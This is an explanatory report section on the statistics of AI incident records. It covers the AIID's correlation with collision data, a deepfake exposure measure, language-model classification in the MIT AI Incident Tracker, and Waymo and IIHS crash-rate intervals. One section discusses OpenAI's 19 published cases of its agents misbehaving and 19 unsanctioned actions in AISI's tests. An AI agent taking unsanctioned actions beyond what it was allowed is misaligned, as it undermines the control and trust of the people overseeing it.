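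The monthly counts had a correlation of 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for reporting delays never produced a significant correlation. Selective press coverage could explain this, but a sparse record would give a weak correlation even without it. If the AIID captured a random one in 15 of the collisions, and the collisions followed a Poisson distribution, the expected correlation would be only 0.26. With 74 independent months, the interval for the observed correlation is about −0.11 to 0.34, which includes 0.26. The sources also differ in scope, because the AIID includes some incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. The comparison therefore shows that the AIID is a poor guide to monthly changes in collisions, but not how biased the press is.

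The researchers then read the AIID reports and identified several turning points, including Cruise's expansion in California in 2022 and its withdrawal in October 2023. They present this as evidence that experts can find changes the statistical analysis misses. But the test was not blind, because the researchers already knew the industry's history. The turning points also mark changes in how much the cars drove, and do not show whether risk per mile changed.

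For deepfakes there is no mandatory record to check against, so the study measured exposure by the number of GitHub users who had starred eight deepfake tools, with older stars counting for less. After adjusting for this and for Google searches, it found a lasting rise in incidents from March 2022, a year before the raw counts surged. The result held when old stars were discounted at different rates. But all these versions rely on stars, which measure programmers' interest, not the number of deepfakes people make. If the typical user began making ten times as many deepfakes, the estimated risk per unit of exposure would rise even though each deepfake was no more harmful.

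### Classifying incidents with language models

Totals are of limited use to a regulator who wants to know which kinds of harm are growing, so someone has to sort the incidents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker gives this task to a language model, which reads the AIID reports on each incident and classifies it in five ways:

- the severity of the harm, rated separately for ten types of harm
- the risk level under the EU AI Act
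- the cause, including whether the harm was intentional and at what stage of the system's life it arose
- one of seven broad domains, such as discrimination or malicious use
- one of 24 narrower subdomains.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of this process on ten incidents. Two human experts first classified the incidents independently. Their weighted kappa for severity was 0.31, which is only "fair" agreement on the usual scale. They then settled their differences, and the researchers compared eight AI models against the experts' joint answers. Claude Opus 4.6 matched those answers at least as well as the experts had matched each other on all five classifications, but only after the researchers revised the instructions for the EU AI Act levels.

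The researchers made those revisions using the same ten incidents, so the final result is probably too favourable. They plan to check it on other incidents. Ten incidents would also be too few even if an AI model matched every label, because by the calculation used for zero counts it could still be wrong on up to 26% of incidents.

Classification errors matter most for rare categories. Suppose 5% of incidents are severe, and a classifier recognises 90% of these but also labels 5% of the others as severe. It would label 9.25% of all incidents as severe, and about half of those labels would be wrong. If the true share doubled to 10%, the labelled share would rise only to 13.5%, so a doubling would look like a 46% increase. Changing the classifier partway through a series could create a trend even if the true share stayed the same. MIT plans to avoid this by reclassifying the full set of reports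 when it changes its AI model and instructions.

### OpenAI's 19 published cases

Companies also publish their own incidents. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These are separate from the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests, for which AISI also published the number of runs.

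OpenAI's cases show that such failures happen outside the laboratory, and that at least 19 have occurred if each case is a separate event. Individual cases can also help other developers look for the same fault. But the cases are not enough to calculate a failure rate, which also requires the number of agent sessions and the share of failures that OpenAI detected and chose to publish. A Poisson error bar of 19 ± 8.5 would have no clear meaning, because the count did not come from a defined process of repeated sampling.

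The concentration in May and June is just as hard to interpret, because OpenAI may have searched the logs from those months more thoroughly. The set also cannot be used to compare OpenAI with other companies, because a developer that looks for failures and publishes them will appear worse than one that does neither. Ranking companies by such tallies would give them a reason to publish less.

### Crashes per million miles

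Incident tallies are more useful when exposure is measured, as it is for autonomous vehicles. Waymo publishes the miles its cars drive without a human driver in each city, along with identifiers that link its crashes to federal records. Up to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes that set off an airbag, the rates were 0.29 for Waymo and 1.61 for human drivers.

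Waymo calculates exact Poisson intervals for its crash rates and a Clopper–Pearson interval for the percentage reduction. The Clopper–Pearson interval treats Waymo's share of all the crashes as binomial, with a probability that depends only on the two mileages and the rate ratio. Both methods are valid for small counts but assume that φ is 1. Waymo's description of its methods mentions no test for overdispersion.

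This hardly matters for the overall comparison, because φ would have to be about 140 before the 95% interval for the rate ratio reached 1.

It matters more for the size of the reduction. The table below shows Waymo's published rates multiplied by its mileage in each city. The last column shows how many crashes Waymo would have had if its reduction were the same everywhere.

| City | Waymo's injury crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | Waymo's crashes at a uniform 82% reduction |
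|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 52 | 180 | 71% | 32 |
| San Francisco | 55 | 553 | 90% | 99 |
| Los Angeles | 58 | 167 | 65% | 30 |
| Austin | 11 | 68 | 84% | 12 |
| Atlanta | 7 | 56 | 87% | 10 |

The Pearson estimate of φ from the second and last columns is about 15. A Poisson interval for Waymo's reduction in these five cities alone runs from 79% to 85%. An interval for the average reduction in other cities of this kind has to treat the cities as the sampled units. That quasi-Poisson interval, using the t value for five cities, runs from about 61% to 92%. Five cities give only a rough estimate of φ, but they are enough to show that the Poisson interval is too narrow for new cities.

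Most of the variation comes from the human benchmark. Waymo's rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 crashes per million miles, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. Human drivers may face very different risks in these cities, or they may report crashes to the police at different rates. Waymo raises the benchmark because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and it acknowledges that this share may vary by place. Without the adjustment, the overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

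The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, handled unequal reporting differently. Teoh and colleagues there read the descriptions of automated-vehicle crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They considered only 22% reportable or possibly reportable. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

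A Poisson interval for that reduction would run from about 59% to 75%, but the researchers' judgments about which crashes were reportable could affect the estimate more than chance. If they had wrongly excluded half of the reportable crashes, the true reduction would be 36%. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

For San Francisco, IIHS found a 35% reduction in police-reportable crashes and Waymo found a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The two analyses covered different outcomes and periods, and they used different benchmarks. IIHS used the average for the whole urban area, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes. A larger φ or a sandwich standard error could not reconcile the two figures.

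IIHS could not make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors. The same federal order required them to report crashes, but no national rule requires them to report mileage, and they publish little or none of it.
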